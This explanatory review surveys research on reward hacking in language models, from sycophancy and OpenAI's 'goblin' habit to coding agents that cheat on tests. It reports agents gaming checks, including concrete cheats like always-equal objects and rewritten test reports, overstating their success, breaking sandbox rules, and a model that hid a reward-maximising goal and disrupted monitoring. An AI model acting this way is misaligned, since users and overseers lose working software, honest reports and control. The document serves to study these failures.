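If sycophancy came only from hacking a reward model, models trained without one should not be sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pre-trained models to finished assistants. It gave each model multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the model's answer probabilities.

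The *gap* is the logarithm of the model's probability for its own answer minus the logarithm of its probability for the suggested one. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, a gap of 2.1. A push of 1.5 would not change its answer. The same push would change the answer if the probabilities were 60% and 30%, a gap of 0.7. A model can therefore change its answer less often because it is more confident, and post-training made all of these models more confident.

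The pre-trained models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After post-training, most models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, this was worst after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in the OLMo 2 family it increased at every stage. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the results suggest that reward models are not the only cause of sycophancy.

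### Answer changes under pushback

One common test asks a question, challenges the answer and counts how often the model changes it. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an earlier experiment found that a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Longer tests repeat the challenge. SYCON Bench, for example, pushes back for five rounds and records when the model first gives in. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user never offers a good reason to change, so the test can't distinguish a firm model from a stubborn one.

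Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 such tests on 11 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user asked for the answer again without objecting. On 240 short moral dilemmas, the results depended heavily on how the challenge was worded. The table shows the increase over that comparison, in percentage points, in the share of answers that changed when the user gave the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and when the user mildly disputed the answer without naming another.

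| | Opposite opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A ranking based on one kind of pushback barely predicts a ranking based on the other. Opus 5 hardly changed its position in response to the opposite opinion or the mild dispute, even on dilemmas where its own answers varied.

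Moral dilemmas have no agreed solution, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to test whether changing an answer made it better or worse. When the user gave the opposite opinion, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers about 51 points more often than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing new work. Measuring only how often answers changed would make both models look sycophantic, though only Haiku became less reliable. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in ordinary use.

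### Agreement with false claims, and praise

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement with false claims by writing 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim whose validity was known. An AI grader counted a fault when a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. Among 14 models released between 2024 and 2026, the fault rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it.

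Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. A profile changes only the model's input, so this part of the problem can appear without further optimisation.

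Praise is harder to score because some of it is deserved. Sharma and colleagues asked models to comment on the same poem or argument with and without a line such as "I really like this", so any difference in tone could only come from the user's opinion. This test detects bias toward that opinion, but a model that praised everything equally would pass the test.

Comparing the model with people can catch that. Some tests use Reddit posts in which the writer asks whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and readers have already replied. In an invented example, if a model reassured the writer in 70% of cases and readers did so in 40%, the model's excess would be 30 points. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), researchers check whether answers to such posts validate the writer's feelings, avoid clear advice and accept the writer's version of events without question. The result depends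 heavily on which people the model is compared with, since strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend or a counsellor.

These measurements describe finished models. A high score doesn't show that reward hacking caused it, and few tests measure the same model before and after RLHF.

### Where the goblins came from

Uses of the word "goblin" are easier to count automatically than instances of sycophancy. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find these increases especially alarming.

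The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful, accounted for 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" but only 2.5% of its responses. The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

The instruction to be playful explained some of this, but the word was also becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above those without. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much the scores differed. Even with 21 datasets, the smallest number that gives this percentage, chance alone would produce such a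 lopsided result only about 1% of the time.

A reward that scores one answer at a time can't easily penalise this habit, because a single goblin metaphor may be charming and becomes a fault only when goblins appear in answer after answer. The reward in Raychev and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, and the story-writing models learned to begin nearly every story with the same line.

OpenAI then tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although only the Nerdy answers had received the reward. The rise without the instruction may have been small in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase from a much lower starting point adds fewer mentions. But it suggests that the model had learned a habit that extended beyond the Nerdy instruction.

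A later model could also pick up the habit by imitation, without receiving the original reward, because developers often use a model's own answers as examples in later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and the creatures appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for relevant cases. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the instruction after GPT-5.5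 came out, and that OpenAI published its explanation the following week.

### How well OpenAI traced the two faults

OpenAI's goblin investigation is more convincing than its explanation of the GPT-4o update. In the goblin case, it compared answers to the same task, found the reward that favoured the creatures and followed the habit through training. It calls its GPT-4o explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the rollback how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

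OpenAI didn't publish a comparison for either fault in which it trained the same model twice and changed only the suspect reward. Outsiders can't check its work because they have no access to the rewards or the training data. The company had some incentive to present both faults as understood and fixed, though its accounts of both also include embarrassing admissions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one model with a judge told to prioritise it and another with a judge told to prioritise its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the second. The first group's rate was higher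 for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. For values picked at random, the difference went in both directions. So a well-meant reward can make a model more sycophantic, but the effect here was small, and the judge was a language model rather than users.

The two episodes also differ in how they affected users. The GPT-4o update comes close to reward hacking in the strict sense, since the new model pleased users in tests but was worse by OpenAI's own standards. The update also made user approval a poorer guide to quality, but OpenAI published no figures for how many more wrong or harmful answers the model gave. The goblins fit the loose sense of reward hacking. They raised a reward without improving the answers, and nobody has shown that they made the answers less accurate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,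 counts them as reward hacking and stresses the feedback loop between models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treats them as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training.

A less worrying reading is that both faults were ordinary tuning errors. OpenAI combines many rewards, each with its quirks, and sometimes gets the balance wrong. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and the remedies for the goblins were simple once it knew the cause. On this view, the episodes show that developers can find and repair a bad reward in a deployed system.

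This is a fair description of the GPT-4o rollback. It fits the goblins less well, because OpenAI did not retire the Nerdy personality until about four months after the first count, and the habit still reached the next model. Both faults were also unusually easy to notice. Users could see the extravagant flattery, and OpenAI could search its records for a particular word. If a reward had taught the model to leave out caveats, OpenAI would have had no odd word to search for, and users might have rated the answers more highly.

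## Coding agents that cheat on tests

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins to rewards for answers that people were supposed to like. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs until it finishes a task. During training, developers also reward it when its program passes automatic tests, which don't require a person to judge the result.

A test score is also a proxy for what the user wants. A program can pass every test without doing what the user wanted, and an agent that controls a computer may be able to find the expected answers or change the tests. Human feedback may play no part in teaching it to do this. Cheating by coding agents is therefore good evidence about reward hacking, but it is evidence against RLHF only if human feedback contributed to the cheating.

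### Test rewards and human feedback

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models the same multi-step computing tasks, such as analysing logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Every task had an honest solution, but there were also shortcuts, such as a file of answers near the input data or a checker that looked only at a report's format. Thaman logged what each agent did and counted an exploit whenever it took a shortcut, even if its final answer was right. The exploit rate is the share of runs with an exploit. In a manual check of 100 runs, Thaman found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

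Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek then post-trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero skipped that step and went directly to reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks of its answers instead of a reward model trained on human feedback.

| Exploit rate | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
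| Data processing | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log analysis | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up programs | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing records | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

The exact figures for V3 are puzzling because the published rates can't be simple proportions. Thaman's sample sizes imply about 70 observations per model for each kind of task, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%. But the overall gap of 13 points is far too large to come from rounding or chance.

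The comparison shows that a model can learn to cheat without any human feedback. It doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two models differ in their whole post-training, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero was also trained without the supervised examples that might have taught it to follow instructions more faithfully.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o, a chat model trained with RLHF, had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while the company's reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. If RLHF were the main cause, GPT-4o should have cheated more. But outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI trained any of these models, and the reasoning models may differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

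Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that avoids some of these problems by following one model through training. The researchers taught versions of o3 what users and developers wanted and what the grading algorithm would reward, then tested what the model did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew as training went on. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the score, although a grader can apply human preferences or automatic tests.

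However, rewarding a model with flawed tests doesn't always teach it to cheat, and the effect can depend on the model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and expected models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models from the Qwen family learned them very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for some. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit of using exploits over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

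### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what an agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

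The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a\,(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $H$ is the time horizon, and $a$ is how quickly success becomes less likely each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $H$, the probability of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model might finish in minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* warns against confusing the horizon with how long the model can run.

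METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though METR's summary doesn't include an exact rate. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

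| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest and equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The tasks take people a day at most, so that figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for the estimate without those runs extends to more than five years of full-time work.

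### Why rescoring the runs doesn't recover the model's ability

METR's usual rule isn't necessarily the right one. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Suppose a model's true time horizon is 8 hours. When it doesn't cheat, it completes 65% of tasks that take a person 4 hours and 35% of those that take 16 hours, which corresponds to $a = 0.6$. Now suppose it sometimes cheats, and the automatic scorer counts every cheated task as a success. The table gives the task length at which the measured success rate would be 50%.

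| Treatment of cheating runs | Model cheats in a quarter of the runs it would otherwise fail | Model cheats in a quarter of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Discarded | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| Successes | 18 hours | 18 hours |

If the model cheats only when it would otherwise fail, counting the runs where it cheats as failures measures its ability correctly. If it cheats regardless of whether it could have solved the task, that rule underestimates its ability by more than half, and discarding those runs is correct. To choose between the rules, METR would have to know what the model would have done in each run without cheating, which the record of a run doesn't show.

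Counting cheating as success is wrong in both cases, and it makes the time horizon meaningless when cheating is common. If the model cheated in half of the runs it would otherwise fail, it would pass at least half of the tasks at every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A very high time horizon can therefore reflect how often a model cheats more than how well it programs.

METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Those scores could also include undetected cheating, but cheating would make Sol look more capable than it was, so this doesn't undermine METR's conclusion much. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions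 because of their review.

Cheating also makes comparisons between models unfair. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a loophole effectively penalises models that follow the intent of their instructions. In the invented example, an honest model would score 8 hours and an equally able model that cheats would score 18.

Public coding benchmarks have the same problem. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to fix faults in real software. In 63% of the successful runs, the auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the score a poor guide to how the agent would handle a fault that nobody has fixed yet, although a customer may want an agent to look up existing fixes.

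### Exploit rates and what raises them

The simplest way to measure cheating is to read the record of each run and count exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with an automated monitor on its cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested for cheating broke the rules in some runs.

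The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports exploit rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences among the OpenAI models. Sol didn't stand out in these runs, although it had in METR's evaluation.

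*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports much higher rates on another set of cybersecurity challenges. Without any instruction against cheating, 21 of 22 models cheated, and models attempted it on a third of all tasks. Of the runs that passed, 37.1% involved cheating. At that rate, a model with a reported pass rate of 50% would have solved about 31% of the tasks honestly. These figures may differ from AISI's partly because other evaluations include default instructions against cheating.

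Instructions not to cheat help, but not reliably. Rogero reproduces figures from tests that METR ran in 2025, in which the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. When METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. These results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

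Harder tasks also lead to more cheating. Thaman made a harder version of each task by adding data, tightening time limits and introducing decoys, but left the possible shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.2% and 1.8% of runs on the harder ones. Either of these small increases could be due to chance, but chance can't explain a rise in all 13 models.

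Agents cheated much more often when Thaman chained five tasks together than in shorter chains. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Agents may therefore be most likely to cheat where users also find it hardest to check the result.

Thaman made the environment more secure by protecting the grading files, checking each step and removing the agents' access to unnecessary files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the agents could evidently do most of the work honestly. But the changes only removed opportunities to cheat and didn't alter the models, so the same agents might still cheat in a less secure environment.

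### Impossible tasks and hidden tests

Finding exploits in the record of a run requires a person, an AI judge or a set of rules to recognise them. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), largely avoids this need by giving models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. A model that passes must have exploited the tests, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate.

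A model may score zero because it refused to cheat or because it failed to find a way, and the score doesn't show which. Thaman regards the benchmark as a measure of whether a model can cheat when no solution exists, while Thaman's own tasks measure whether it will cheat when it doesn't have to. A high score can also be ambiguous. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that an agent may notice the contradictory tests, repair them and openly report the change, which a user might consider helpful.

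*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating on longer coding projects by comparing pass rates on tests the agent can see and tests it can't. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A large gap means the agent wrote its program to pass the visible tests rather than to meet the user's specification, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did.

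The gap between results on the visible and hidden tests directly measures a loss of reliability, since a user who relies on the visible tests will expect a better program than the one they have. But not every gap is a hack, because an honest programmer can also overlook a case that only the hidden tests cover. A more serious problem is that the gap can miss a hack. An agent that manages to read the hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to do, can pass both sets and show no gap.

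Hidden tests may also add little to a review of the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. It compared hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited files against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But the problems were short and self-contained, and a long project may be harder for a judge to follow.

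### What agents report afterwards

Most users read an agent's final report but don't run hidden tests or read through everything it did. An agent that takes a shortcut but says so does much less damage, because the user can reject the work. Truthful reporting is therefore a separate and important part of reliability.

AISI asked models after their runs whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than 50% of the time. Sometimes a model described its action accurately but claimed that the rules allowed it. AISI says the model may have misunderstood the rules, so a failure to admit wrongdoing was not necessarily a lie. Either way, the model's answer doesn't warn the user that anything was wrong.

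Reading the model's reasoning before it acts doesn't reliably catch cheating either. Thaman found no explicit justification in 28% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. In the other 72%, the models usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so a monitor that looked for signs of guilt could miss it. In AISI's tests, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

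AISI's results have a similar limitation because its monitor can miss exploits, so the institute treats the rates as lower bounds. It reviews its published capability results by hand and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them.

### Gray Swan's tracker and the gap between models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing exploit rates for the newest models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Exploits include tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

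OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had an exploit rate of 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. The announcement by Gray Swan (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which doesn't quite match Faisal's account, where the lowest rate is 0.8%. The estimates are rough because there were only 25 scenarios. The interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference between its rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

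Not all capable agents cheat often, which suggests that training on imperfect tests doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. Opus 5.5 also had a much lower rate than its predecessor Opus 5, at 14.1%, so a developer can apparently release a stronger model that cheats less. This fits Skalse and colleagues' point that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking.

The same models' results are less reassuring on CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues published in September 2026. The benchmark has ten categories, from mathematical research to board games, and most of its tasks contain a clue that leads to an improper source of help. Using the clue counts as cheating, but just finding it doesn't.

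| | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7% to 9.5% | 47% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

Opus 5.5 does well on both tests, and Grok and Gemini do badly on both overall. GPT-6 Astra is among the most honest models in Gray Swan's test but cheats nearly half the time in CheatBench. Even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical tasks, while Gemini, which has the worst rate in the tracker, rarely cheated on CheatBench's software tasks. A model's exploit rate on one kind of work therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

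Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect how often agents cheat. CheatBench's chess task came from another study, whose prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Some agents might reasonably have read the original prompt as permission to use a chess program. Reminders to work independently also reduced cheating in many cases, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

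A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to avoid the exploits that evaluators look for. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. Developers now have a commercial reason to do well on public tests of cheating, and if they train against those tests, the exploit rate becomes another proxy. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to escape detection.

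Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and publishes the results, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its tracker gives good evidence that frequent cheating isn't inevitable. No one has yet shown that a capable agent can be trained on imperfect tests and never cheat. The results from harder tasks suggest that a cheating rate of zero on one test doesn't prove an agent never cheats.

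### Whether abler models cheat more

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero summarises three of the comparisons. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found less reward hacking overall from more capable models.

Other tests don't settle whether cheating increases with ability. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks training methods matter more than ability. Phan and colleagues report that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. Among Thaman's 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates is only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated, while o3 completed 87.9% and had an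 exploit rate of 11.8%.

These findings needn't contradict each other, because ability has two opposite effects. A more capable model gets stuck less often, which tends to reduce cheating, but when it does get stuck it's more likely to find an exploit. Suppose a weak model gets stuck on 60% of tasks and finds an exploit in 20% of those cases, while a strong model gets stuck on 20% and finds one in 60%. If both use every exploit they find, each cheats on 12% of the tasks. On harder tasks, where the strong model also gets stuck 60% of the time, its cheating rate would rise to 36%. A fixed benchmark will therefore tend to understate how often newer models would cheat on the harder work people give them.

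The exploit rate also doesn't measure how much harm each exploit does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Such a run would add no more to the exploit rate than one in which an agent copied an answer from a nearby file. So even if more capable models don't cheat more often, AISI warns that the damage from each case could grow.

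Cheating that succeeds during training can also strengthen a model's habit of cheating. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed it. OpenAI removed their access and fixed the faults they had used, but continued the training. Within days, the models had found another way to use the system. Anthropic has run an experiment to test whether a habit learned like this spreads to other kinds of behaviour.

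### Overstated success in real use

Most of this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed to elicit cheating. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding agents for real work. It searched for agents that overstated how well they had done a task or tried to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that both behaviours were common and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

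If that rate applied generally, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would see about one severe case per working week. The less severe cases may matter more for everyday reliability, because users have to check everything if an agent often reports unfinished work as finished. But the people in these transcripts may not be typical users, and an agent can overstate its success because it has misjudged its own work.

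*Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in real use, from small annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. The post argues that this happens because reinforcement learning has taught models that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone. This fits the evidence from DeepSeek's models, but a collection of bad cases can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The transcripts also can't show which reward taught an agent to overstate its success. Automatic tests don't check the agent's report, so the habit could come from human feedback, if the people or reward models rating the reports favored confident accounts of finished work.

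## Anthropic's experiment with a model that learned to cheat

A coding agent that cheats on tests delivers bad programs, and an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that such an agent may also be unsafe to trust with other work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat. According to Rogero's summary, the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This made the fault harder to find, although RLHF hadn't caused it in this experiment.

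### Three ways to pass any test

MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the cheats, so it didn't have to discover them by itself. They either explained the cheats in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them, written to look like ordinary pre-training text. AISI researchers later copied both methods, which Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

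The model then worked on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where it earned reward by passing tests. Three cheats worked:

- The program could exit with a signal of success before the tests had checked anything.
- It could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. If the right answer is 42, the comparison succeeds, as it would for any other number.
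- It could add a file that changes the test report to "passed".

None of these cheats depends on the problem, so a model that has learned one can earn full reward on every vulnerable task without solving any. Reinforcement learning will therefore strongly favour the cheat once the model has tried it a few times.

### Bad behaviour outside the coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues used six evaluations to test for wider misbehaviour. In some, they asked the model questions, for instance about its goals. In others, they put it in situations where it could disrupt a monitoring system, blame a colleague or accept an offer to copy itself out of its developer's control.

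Training on the synthetic documents hadn't raised the model's overall score for misbehaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, misbehaviour rose sharply in all of the evaluations at the point when the model learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in these ways. In one example, when the researchers asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its hidden reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward, and then gave a friendly, reassuring answer.

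The timing suggests that using the cheats caused the harm, since knowing about them had not. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had learned from its pre-training text that cheating goes together with other bad conduct. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a shift from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why learning to cheat on tests could affect how a model treats a colleague.

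### Clean in chat, but not in agent tasks

The researchers next gave the cheating model RLHF safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misaligned behaviour fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones.

The 70% is a share of the misbehavior rate before RLHF, not the share of tests in which the model misbehaved afterward. Suppose the model had misbehaved in 20% of each kind of test before RLHF, and that the rate on agent tasks afterward was the full 70% of that. With these invented starting rates, the results would be as follows.

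| Share of tests with misbehaviour | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tests | 20% | 0% |
| Agent tests | 20% | 14% |
| A mixed set, nine tenths of it chat | 20% | 1.4% |

A developer who looked only at the mixed set would see misbehaviour fall by 93% and miss that it fell by only 30% when the model was used as an agent.

More chat tests wouldn't help. If a model answers 3,000 chat prompts without a fault, its fault rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. But we can't use that result to estimate its fault rate when it has files to edit and commands to run, unless there is some reason to think the two rates change together. In Anthropic's experiment, they changed together when the model learned to cheat, but not during RLHF.

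This is unsurprising given how RLHF works. Training maximises the penalised reward averaged over the training prompts. If a policy that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well in chat but sabotages agent tasks give the same answers to chat prompts, they get the same reward and KL penalty, so chat-only training can't favour the honest one. Which one the developers get depends on how far the model generalises from chat. Agent tasks look very different from chats because they include tools, files and a long record of earlier steps, so a model can easily learn to treat the two differently.

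The RLHF stage need not have involved any reward hacking of its own, because even a reward model that scored every chat answer correctly would have left the same gap. The hacking happened earlier, with the test-based reward. RLHF damaged the fourth kind of reliability, which is whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

Developers have since missed serious faults in released models. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added evaluations for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic doesn't say that RLHF had hidden the problem, but it responded by testing agents on agent tasks.

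### Preventing the cheating, or permitting it

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the RLHF training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

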